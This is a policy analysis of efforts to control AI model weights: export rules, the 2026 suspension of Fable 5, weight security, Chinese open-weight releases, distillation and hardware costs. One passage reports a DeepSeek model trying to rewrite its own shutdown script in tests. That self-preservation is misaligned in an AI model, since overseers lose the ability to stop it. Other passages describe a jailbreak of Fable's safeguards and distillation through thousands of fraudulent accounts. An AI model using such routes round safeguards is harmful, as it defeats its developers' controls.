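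In 2017, Operation Bayonet used this displacement to trap users. Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa in June and kept it running. In early July, American authorities and their partners closed AlphaBay, then the largest market. Its users flocked to Hansa, where the police collected information about them for several weeks before closing it. In *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh followed sellers who moved to the next big market. Those from AlphaBay tended to keep their names, while those from Hansa more often took new ones, giving up the reputations they had built. The operation apparently did more damage than an ordinary closure because it made sellers afraid of being recognised.

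Someone downloading a model depends less on the supplier's reputation than a drug buyer does, because they can check the file by comparing its hash with a published one. This suggests that planting fake copies would do little to discourage experienced users. Running a download site as a trap could still frighten people where possessing the weights is illegal.

*Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy et al., 2020) examined 24 sudden market closures using records of 133 million Bitcoin transactions. After every closure, users moved quickly to other markets. Those who moved had been more active than those who did not, so the closures seem to have driven away casual customers while most of the trade continued. Some of those who seemed to leave may have returned under identities the researchers could not link to them.

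### Piracy sites and casual users

Pirated films are closer to model weights than drugs are, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In January 2012 American authorities closed Megaupload, a file-sharing site that carried many pirated films. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, studied digital film sales in 12 countries. They tested whether sales rose more where a larger share of internet users had visited Megaupload, which in simplified form means estimating:

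change in film sales = a + b × Megaupload use before the closure

If the closure made no difference, *b* should be about zero. Danaher and Smith found that *b* was positive, and estimated that the closure had raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. The films were still available on other piracy sites, but some people evidently found it easier to pay than to look for them there.

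*Catch Me If You Can* (Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert, 2018) describes a different outcome in Germany after the closure of kino.to, a popular site for pirated films. The study used the browsing records of 20,000 people in Germany and three comparison countries. Most users quickly switched to other pirate sites, and few turned to legal ones. Piracy was then spread over more sites, which made it harder to disrupt again.

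British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014, which let researchers compare the effects of small and large blocks. Danaher and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase use of legal services, because people went to other pirate sites or got round the block. Blocking 53 sites at once reduced piracy and raised use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12 percent among those affected.

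These results suggest that removing a model from one website would do little, while removing it from most of the well-known ones would deter some casual users. But film viewers could legally watch the same film elsewhere. Someone who wants a model for a prohibited purpose has no legal alternative and may search longer.

Casual users also don't need to run a model themselves. Runware, a company that runs models for paying customers, listed 3,928 of the models that Wang and colleagues had classed as harmful. Removing download pages would not affect these customers unless such companies also withdrew the models. Nobody has measured how many of Civitai's former users gave up after the ban.

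### Which weights US export law covers

The US export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about ten times the level that CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* associates with GPT-4. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for some approved companies operating in allied countries. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* says the rule also covered certain closed weights produced outside the United States, which CSIS ties to the use of American-controlled chips.

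The rule exempted published weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* also notes. A foreign company that trained a powerful model on American chips would therefore have needed a licence to send the weights to a single customer, but not to publish them. CSIS warned that this might encourage open releases. The incentive would probably have been weak for companies that sell access to their models, since others could run the models without paying them if the weights were published.

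The weights rule was never enforced. BIS gave companies 120 days after publication to comply, and in May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it.

Even without this exemption, American law would barely cover published weights. Export regulations generally exclude software that is already widely available, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Congress could change that, and in 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban exporting any AI model to China or importing one from there. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* expects models to get past such controls. A developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, and a single customer could still pass it on. The article favors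 assessing each model before release and giving only vetted researchers access to the riskiest ones.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) also accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain.

### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw a model that had not left its developer's servers. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for cyberdefence. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version.

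Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House official, said the method could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as narrow and the weaknesses it had revealed as minor.

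Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem. But if its tests were right, an attacker could have switched to a model the directive did not cover, so the shutdown would have prevented little harm of the kind described in Amazon's report.

The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

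The directive's legality is doubtful. Anthropic's users never obtain the weights, and according to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department had previously said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The government might argue that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, but the export rules already allow an American company to give a foreigner in the United States a program in machine-readable form, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

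Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights much better than it fits access to a running model. But a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards, and would not have affected its customers. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access.

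For most of those 19 days the supply of Fable 5 was zero, which no crackdown on cocaine or heroin has achieved. The government could cut off supply with one letter to one company because every user depended on Anthropic's servers. If someone had stolen the weights on 11 June, the same letter would have cut off Anthropic's lawful customers, but the thief could have kept running the stolen copy.

### Preventing theft

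Before a theft, a developer knows where its weights are and who can use them, so it can restrict access, watch for unusual activity and fix weaknesses. Afterward, it may not know who has the weights, how many copies exist or which countries they are in. Even if most copies are deleted, anyone who still has one can make more.

One defence relies on the size of the file. A text answer is tiny, while the weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. A company can therefore limit how much data leaves its servers without inconveniencing customers:

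days needed to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ data allowed out per day

If a company let only 20 gigabytes of data leave its systems each day, for example, a thief would need 50 days to copy a terabyte, which gives the company time to notice. The January 2025 rule would have required such limits, along with staff vetting and record-keeping, from companies that wanted broad permission to build data centres abroad.

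In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five levels of security. The highest would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, and they thought developers would probably need government help to reach it. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security measures, including limits on outgoing data. It expected these to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not claim they would stop a state determined to steal its weights.

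Outsiders cannot tell how much better protected the leading models were by late 2026, because companies keep the details of their security secret. The overall risk also depends on how many developers have a model with the same dangerous capability. Suppose four companies have one, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, in one year and about 46 percent over three years. These probabilities are invented, but they show why good security at one company cannot keep a capability out of reach if its competitors are careless.

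## Open-weight releases from China and the copying of closed models

Better security at the leading companies does not stop another developer from giving its own weights away. On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones on some tests. Officials in Washington considered restrictions, American technology companies objected, and by October the Chinese government had drafted controls of its own. These events give some evidence on whether other developers fill the gap when one stops publishing, although none of them amounted to a crackdown.

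### What Kimi K3 can do

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and offered it as an online service for eleven days before releasing the weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights file. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in tests by the evaluator Arena. K3 also finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40 percent less. Moonshot's own benchmarks, however, generally put K3 behind Fable 5.

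K3 was much further behind at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes that test AI models, examined it before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how close the model gets to a working attack. The other simulates a company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

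| Result | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June) | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given as one figure |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

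The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary attacker would have had to get past those safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference in the abilities such an attacker could use was therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

### The dispute over restrictions

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict what the company can import from the United States, or making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The treasury secretary said sanctions were also possible. Other reports, which Anthropic cited, suggested a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models at all.

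Part of the case for acting early is that acting later can be expensive. Seven senators compared Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers installed and then had to remove. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for the removal, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished. Sharma thinks the comparison fails for the weights, because a user can keep a downloaded file forever. But she thinks it holds for related products and services, because customers who build on a Chinese model may come to depend on Chinese cloud services, chips and future releases.

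Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of July 24 opposing broad restrictions. They argue that open weights let universities and small companies use advanced AI without training a model or paying a leading developer for every task. They say customers can also keep their data private and avoid being tied to one supplier. On security, they concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. By early September the letter had more than 230 signatories, according to Sharma.

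Google and OpenAI were among the late signatories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign, and White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. In reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He said a ban on use by American businesses would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses. He worries more that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models, and that danger is the same whether or not it publishes them.

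Amodei proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of closed models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said testing should settle such questions.

Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which other people run open ones. Yet they largely agree about the ban. The best remaining argument for it, which neither side discusses, is that it would cut Moonshot's income. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Sharma cites a report that the company's revenue from paid access has tripled since the release. Losing American customers might therefore leave Moonshot less money for its next model, though nobody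 has estimated how much less.

Sharma also doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful. The restrictions Congress has passed apply only to what the government buys and uses.

### How long open models take to catch up

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model that was equally capable

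UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an equivalent without safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of the lag. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI assessment.

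| Published or tested | Evaluator | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall ability, average | 3 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4, overall ability | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall ability, average since January | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyberattack | about 4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyberattack | 4 to 7 |
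| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyberattack | 6 to 7 |

These figures show no clear trend, partly because the evaluators used different tests, though UK AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more reliable and generally useful than open ones with similar scores.

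More seriously, the formula covers only abilities that open models have already matched. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its figures could not predict how soon open models would make the same jumps. K3 came out three months later and still could not produce the most severe kind of attack on ExploitBench.

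Open models can already do some dangerous work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Starting from a published fix is easier than discovering a flaw, but users who have not yet received the update are just as exposed.

### When a developer stops publishing

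Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, but according to Epoch AI data it offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own service. By then Chinese developers had taken the lead in open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. In November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier.

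Epoch's scores give a rough estimate of how long Meta's decision delayed users of open models. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index of overall ability. Twelve days later Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Epoch equates 8 points with about four months of progress, so the 3.5-point difference is less than two months. The margins of error are wider than that difference, but they are consistent with a short delay.

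Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service, probably for business reasons, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Epoch dates that model's preview to April 20, the day Moonshot published K2.6. The two models scored about the same, so anyone who wanted open weights at that level could use K2.6. Alibaba went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8.

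Stopping Moonshot alone would probably not have delayed an open-weight model with K3's cyber abilities for long either. By mid-October, Epoch ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyberattack. If that ranking included K3, Z.ai had matched or passed Moonshot within three months. As with the six heroin suppliers to Australia, the effect of stopping one supplier depends on how many others can take over, and several Chinese companies could.

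But this is not a clean test of interdiction, because nobody forced Meta or Alibaba to keep a model closed, and the companies that kept publishing faced no new risk. When police arrest a smuggler, by contrast, the remaining smugglers may want more money or leave the business. These cases show that one developer is easy to replace while the others are free to publish, but not what would happen if a government threatened all of them.

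Chinese developers were also advancing for their own reasons, and would probably have released most of these models whatever Meta did. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the US government shut foreigners out of Fable 5 in June. Z.ai can't have trained the model in four days, so the shutdown cannot have caused the release, although it may have sent customers to GLM-5.2. Lawfare reports that another rival, the Japanese company Sakana, advertised a new model as having leading capability without the risk of export controls.

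American chip controls may have encouraged open releases. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese developers turned to open weights after two shocks in late 2022, the chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT. A company with few chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets other people run the model on their own hardware. If this explanation is right, restricting chips helped push model weights beyond anyone's control. There were other reasons too. A director at Zhipu said his company opened its models after seeing DeepSeek's fame, and because Americans would not trust a closed Chinese service.

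Open releases could also end without enforcement. Interconnects predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will have trouble with funding, perhaps as early as late 2026, and that the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later.

### Distillation

Distillation is one reason developers with fewer chips can stay close to the leaders. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Worked solutions are especially useful because they show the steps as well as the result. The developer pays for the questions and some further training, but avoids much of the experimentation that the stronger model required.

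Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is controversial when a company does it to a competitor's model against the terms of use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which helps explain why such traffic can be hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use.

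In September, Anthropic reported a much larger total of nearly 200 million exchanges (Сизов, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, 2026). Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them between May and July. Anthropic blamed seven Chinese developers in all (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The increase since February may reflect better detection as well as more copying.

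The same month, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published numbers do not measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny share of the total. Good answers to difficult questions may be worth far more than ordinary text, but a token count doesn't measure how much more. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones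 but cannot bring them level.

Distillation might also explain K3's uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason the model is weak at cyberattack. A copier can learn only from the answers it receives, and American companies restrict their models' most dangerous cyber abilities. If so, refusing dangerous requests protects against copying as well as direct misuse. But Moonshot might simply have spent little effort on cyberattack.

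The industry letter warns policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. It describes distillation as a normal way to improve and evaluate models, in a long tradition of building on existing technology. It calls unlawful extraction from closed models a legitimate concern that targeted laws and contracts should address. Anthropic agrees with that remedy, so the disagreement is about which distillation counts as misappropriation. When a company pays for answers and breaks the seller's terms, the seller loses some of its lead, but the company has not taken the weights and the seller can go on using its model as before.

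No published work compares distillation with the trade in drug precursors, but the two are similar. Methamphetamine producers got around limits on cold medicine by sending people from shop to shop. In the same way, Chinese developers spread their questions over thousands of accounts and buy access through transfer stations. The limits on cold medicine mainly hurt small laboratories, and identity checks and usage limits on AI services could likewise stop amateurs while only raising costs for large developers.

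Recorded answers are harder to control than cold medicine because training does not use them up. A company can train several models on the same collection or pass it to someone else. If it publishes the weights of a model trained this way, other developers can distil that model without using the American company's service. Limits on distillation would therefore work best on the newest models, whose answers nobody has yet collected. They could lengthen the capability lag, perhaps by months, but could not remove what has already been copied into published models.

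### What Beijing could stop

The Chinese government could stop most of these releases. It controls the territory where the producers work, as the Taliban does in Afghanistan, and it has only a few large companies to watch. Webster infers from the continued releases that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk.

Cheung and Wang argue that open weights benefit Beijing because they spread Chinese technology abroad, give Chinese chipmakers popular models to design for, and let Chinese ministries and banks run AI without a foreign supplier that could cut them off. A Zhipu engineer told them that publishing weights has little effect on China's security, because most people lack the hardware to threaten China with such a model and the United States already has better ones.

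Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the Chinese government's mind, since the government already watches the internet closely. A serious cyberattack, or proof that a model could help make a pathogen, seems more likely to do so. Chinese officials may also expect American developers to encounter new dangers first, which would give the officials a few months to block a similar Chinese release. That would work only if Chinese models stay far enough behind and American companies disclose what went wrong.

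China showed signs of tightening control over open models during 2026. In May, at a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court, the law professor Chen Bing proposed regulating them in three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open models, submit advanced ones to security assessments and export controls, and in principle not publish those that affect national security. CNAS (2026) describes talks between the Commerce Ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to the best models. The options went as far as barring public release. On October 1, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted that China's most powerful models would not remain free to download.

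On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports.

The exemption covers only what is already public, which the government could no longer control anyway. The first release of a restricted model would apparently still need a licence, even if a simpler one. Officials could therefore refuse a release before the model becomes public, which is the only time a refusal can work. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing can stop open releases rather than a decision to do so.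 CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models, with consequences for countries that rely on them for independence in AI.

If China stopped publishing model weights, developers elsewhere might replace only part of the loss. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which scored 5 points below a Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. By Epoch's measure, that gap was two or three months of progress. However, American companies may publish partly because Chinese competitors do, so a Chinese ban could reduce American releases too.

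### DeepSeek's conditions for release

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says the company will rate each model in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. An overall score would not be enough because a model can be harmless in one area and dangerous in another.

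| Tier | Ability in a given area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce risk, testing without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented proof of a safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

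The red lines are levels of danger that DeepSeek says a released model must not reach. K3 would have fallen into the middle tier for cyberattack, because it beat GLM-5.2 but not the leading American models.

The most useful requirement is testing models without guardrails, because the filters around DeepSeek's online service do not come with the downloaded weights. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without such filters and in 12 percent with them.

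The policy resembles the tiered release that Özcan and colleagues had proposed in February. Its weakness is that the tiers depend on what competitors have done. Once another company publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can release anything slightly weaker under standard procedures. This makes some sense, since the weaker model adds little to what attackers already have. But if every developer followed the same rule, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that American export law similarly lets officials lift a control when foreign suppliers offer something comparable.

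DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety analyses. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the top tier bars releasing model weights without documented evidence of safety. The commitment is firm on paper, but outsiders will not know how firmly DeepSeek will hold to it until the company badly wants to release a model that does not meet this condition.

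### Safeguards built into the weights

A developer can also try to make weights safer to publish. Training a finished model to refuse harmful requests is not enough, because whoever holds the weights can often undo that training, as UK AISI and CAISI both point out.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. These models contained much less knowledge of the subject than models trained on all the data, but performed as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

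The method has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be better at working out what its developer removed. Filtering is also less suitable for preventing cyberattacks, because much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming, which customers want. And it has to happen before training, so it can't help with models already public.

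Modular training is meant to avoid some of the drawbacks of filtering by keeping different kinds of knowledge in different parts of a model. A developer could then remove the dangerous part before publishing the weights and keep it for trusted users. Amodei mentioned recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI research company, as a promising example, but gave no results. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea by training small models so that knowledge of a chosen subject collected in parts they could then delete. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a method that suppresses knowledge after training. That is a real obstacle, but a determined group with enough computing power could still overcome it.

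These methods make a dangerous capability harder to obtain from one model. The nearest drug precedent is the crush-resistant OxyContin pill, which led many users to switch to heroin. A safer open model would similarly give attackers a reason to choose another one. It would protect the public only if no equally capable model were available without the same safeguards, so most of the leading open-weight developers would need to adopt them.

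## Copying, running and rebuilding a model

Drug users have to keep buying, but someone who already has a model's weights needs only hardware to run it. Someone without the weights can try to train an equivalent model, and training one gets cheaper every year. The comparisons with drugs are again inferences, and some use invented numbers.

### Copying

Suppose 100 people hold a leaked model, and each has a 2 percent chance of passing it on in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them does is:

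1 − 0.98^100 = 87 percent

If the authorities deleted half of the copies, the chance would still be 64 percent. To get it below 10 percent, they would have to leave no more than five holders. A leak to only 100 people is also small. If 10,000 people had the weights, deleting 99 percent of the copies would leave 100 holders and the same 87 percent chance. The chance also grows over time. Ten remaining holders have an 18 percent chance of passing the model on in one year but an 87 percent chance over ten years.

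Deterring holders with the threat of prison would help as much as deleting their copies. If the threat cut each holder's chance from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the combined chance for 100 holders would fall to 18 percent, the same as if 90 of them had lost their copies. But the threat has to last as long as anyone wants the model, and one person who posts it publicly can create thousands of new holders in a day.

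A trafficker has to replace each shipment he loses, but someone who loses nine of ten copies of a file can copy the last one. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk and take about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

Authorities also have fewer chances to catch someone who downloads a model than someone who buys drugs. If a drug purchase carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of arrest, a weekly buyer has about a 5 percent chance of arrest each year. Someone who downloads a model takes the risk once. There is also hardly any trade to tax, since people usually share weights for free and the recipient doesn't come back for more.

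A partial exception is that models go out of date. A user who always wants the best open-weight model has to find a new file every few months, and a ban could make each search slower or riskier. But someone who wants a particular dangerous capability can stop at the first model that has it.

### The hardware Kimi K3 needs

A copied model is of little use without chips to run it. In *The Chip, Not the Code*, an essay on controlling AI, Gretzinger argues that training a leading model takes an industrial facility, while running a finished one takes modest hardware that authorities can hardly restrict. The hardware needed is less modest for the largest open-weight models.

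K3 stores most of its 2.8 trillion parameters in 4 bits each, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company's description of the model. At 8 bits to the byte, the minimum size is:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes, partly because they store some parameters more precisely, according to a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. To answer quickly, the whole model has to fit in the chips' own memory, with room left for the text it is working on. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the weights, but B300s come in servers of eight.

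The table combines users' reports of how many chips K3 needs with rents from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The number of H100s is only an estimate. A contributor to *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, a discussion on the same site, suggested 21, which would take three eight-chip servers.

| Chip | Number needed | Rent per chip per hour | Total rent per hour |
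|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 8 | $10.85 | $87 |
| B200 | 16 | $9.52 | $152 |
| H200 | 16 | $6.88 | $110 |
| H100 | about 24 | $2.95 | about $71 |

Rents vary between sources. Another price series put the American rent of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, or about $58 an hour for eight.

At $87 an hour, a four-hour evening with K3 costs about $350 and a full week about $14,600. That would not stop a criminal gang, a company, a government or even a determined individual with a salary. But people can't run K3 on a home computer, and constant private use is expensive, at about $760,000 a year.

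Skill may be a bigger obstacle for an amateur than the cost of renting chips. Another Hugging Face user described getting K3 to run on 16 H200s. One widely used program failed because of a memory fault, and a second worked only after two fixes to the setup. But know-how is as easy to copy as weights once someone has written it down, and this user posted the working scripts, so the next person could skip most of that effort.

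Running K3 privately is expensive. In the same report, the 16 chips produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and about 147 a second for 54 requests at once. At $110 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $1,800 with a single request and $210 with 54. A hosting company with many customers can spread the cost further, so most people will find it cheaper to buy answers from one than to run K3 themselves. The host can then refuse a request or close an account, as the developer of a closed model can. Hardware costs therefore push casual users towards companies that governments can regulate, but an attacker who values secrecy can pay to run the model privately.

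A shortage of chips limits the scale of an attack more than it limits access to a model. To handle 5,400 requests at once at the speed this user measured, an attacker would need about 1,600 H200s, costing $11,000 an hour in total. A better setup would need fewer chips, since total output was still rising when the test ended. Someone who wants help with one piece of malicious code, or with a step in making a pathogen, needs only one running copy of the model for a few hours.

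Export controls barely restrict use on this scale. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad requires a licence only above the computing power of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. K3 runs on 16 B200s, so a data centre could run about 20 copies for Chinese customers without a licence. The threshold makes sense for a rule aimed at training, but it leaves plenty of room to run existing models.

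### Cheaper machines and smaller models

K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, because it activates 16 of its 896 specialised parts, called experts. This makes slower, cheaper memory more practical.

*Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes keeping most of the model in the ordinary memory of second-hand servers. For every token, the server has to read 104 billion parameters, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The proposed server has 16 memory channels that can each deliver at most about 25 gigabytes a second, or 400 in total. Roughly calculated, it could therefore produce at most about eight tokens a second, which is slow but usable for one patient person.

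Another suggestion in the deployment discussion is to connect 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop machines from Nvidia. *GPU rental prices*, from overfeed.news, lists their chip with 119 gigabytes of memory at a typical rent of $0.37 an hour. Sixteen would have enough memory for K3 and cost about $6 an hour. But the site listed only five offers in mid-November, and machines rented from different owners would not have the fast connections a cluster needs. The buyer would probably have to purchase all 16.

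A smaller model avoids the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, which take up roughly 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on a single card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Such a card typically rents for less than $1.50 an hour, about a sixtieth of the cost of eight B300s.

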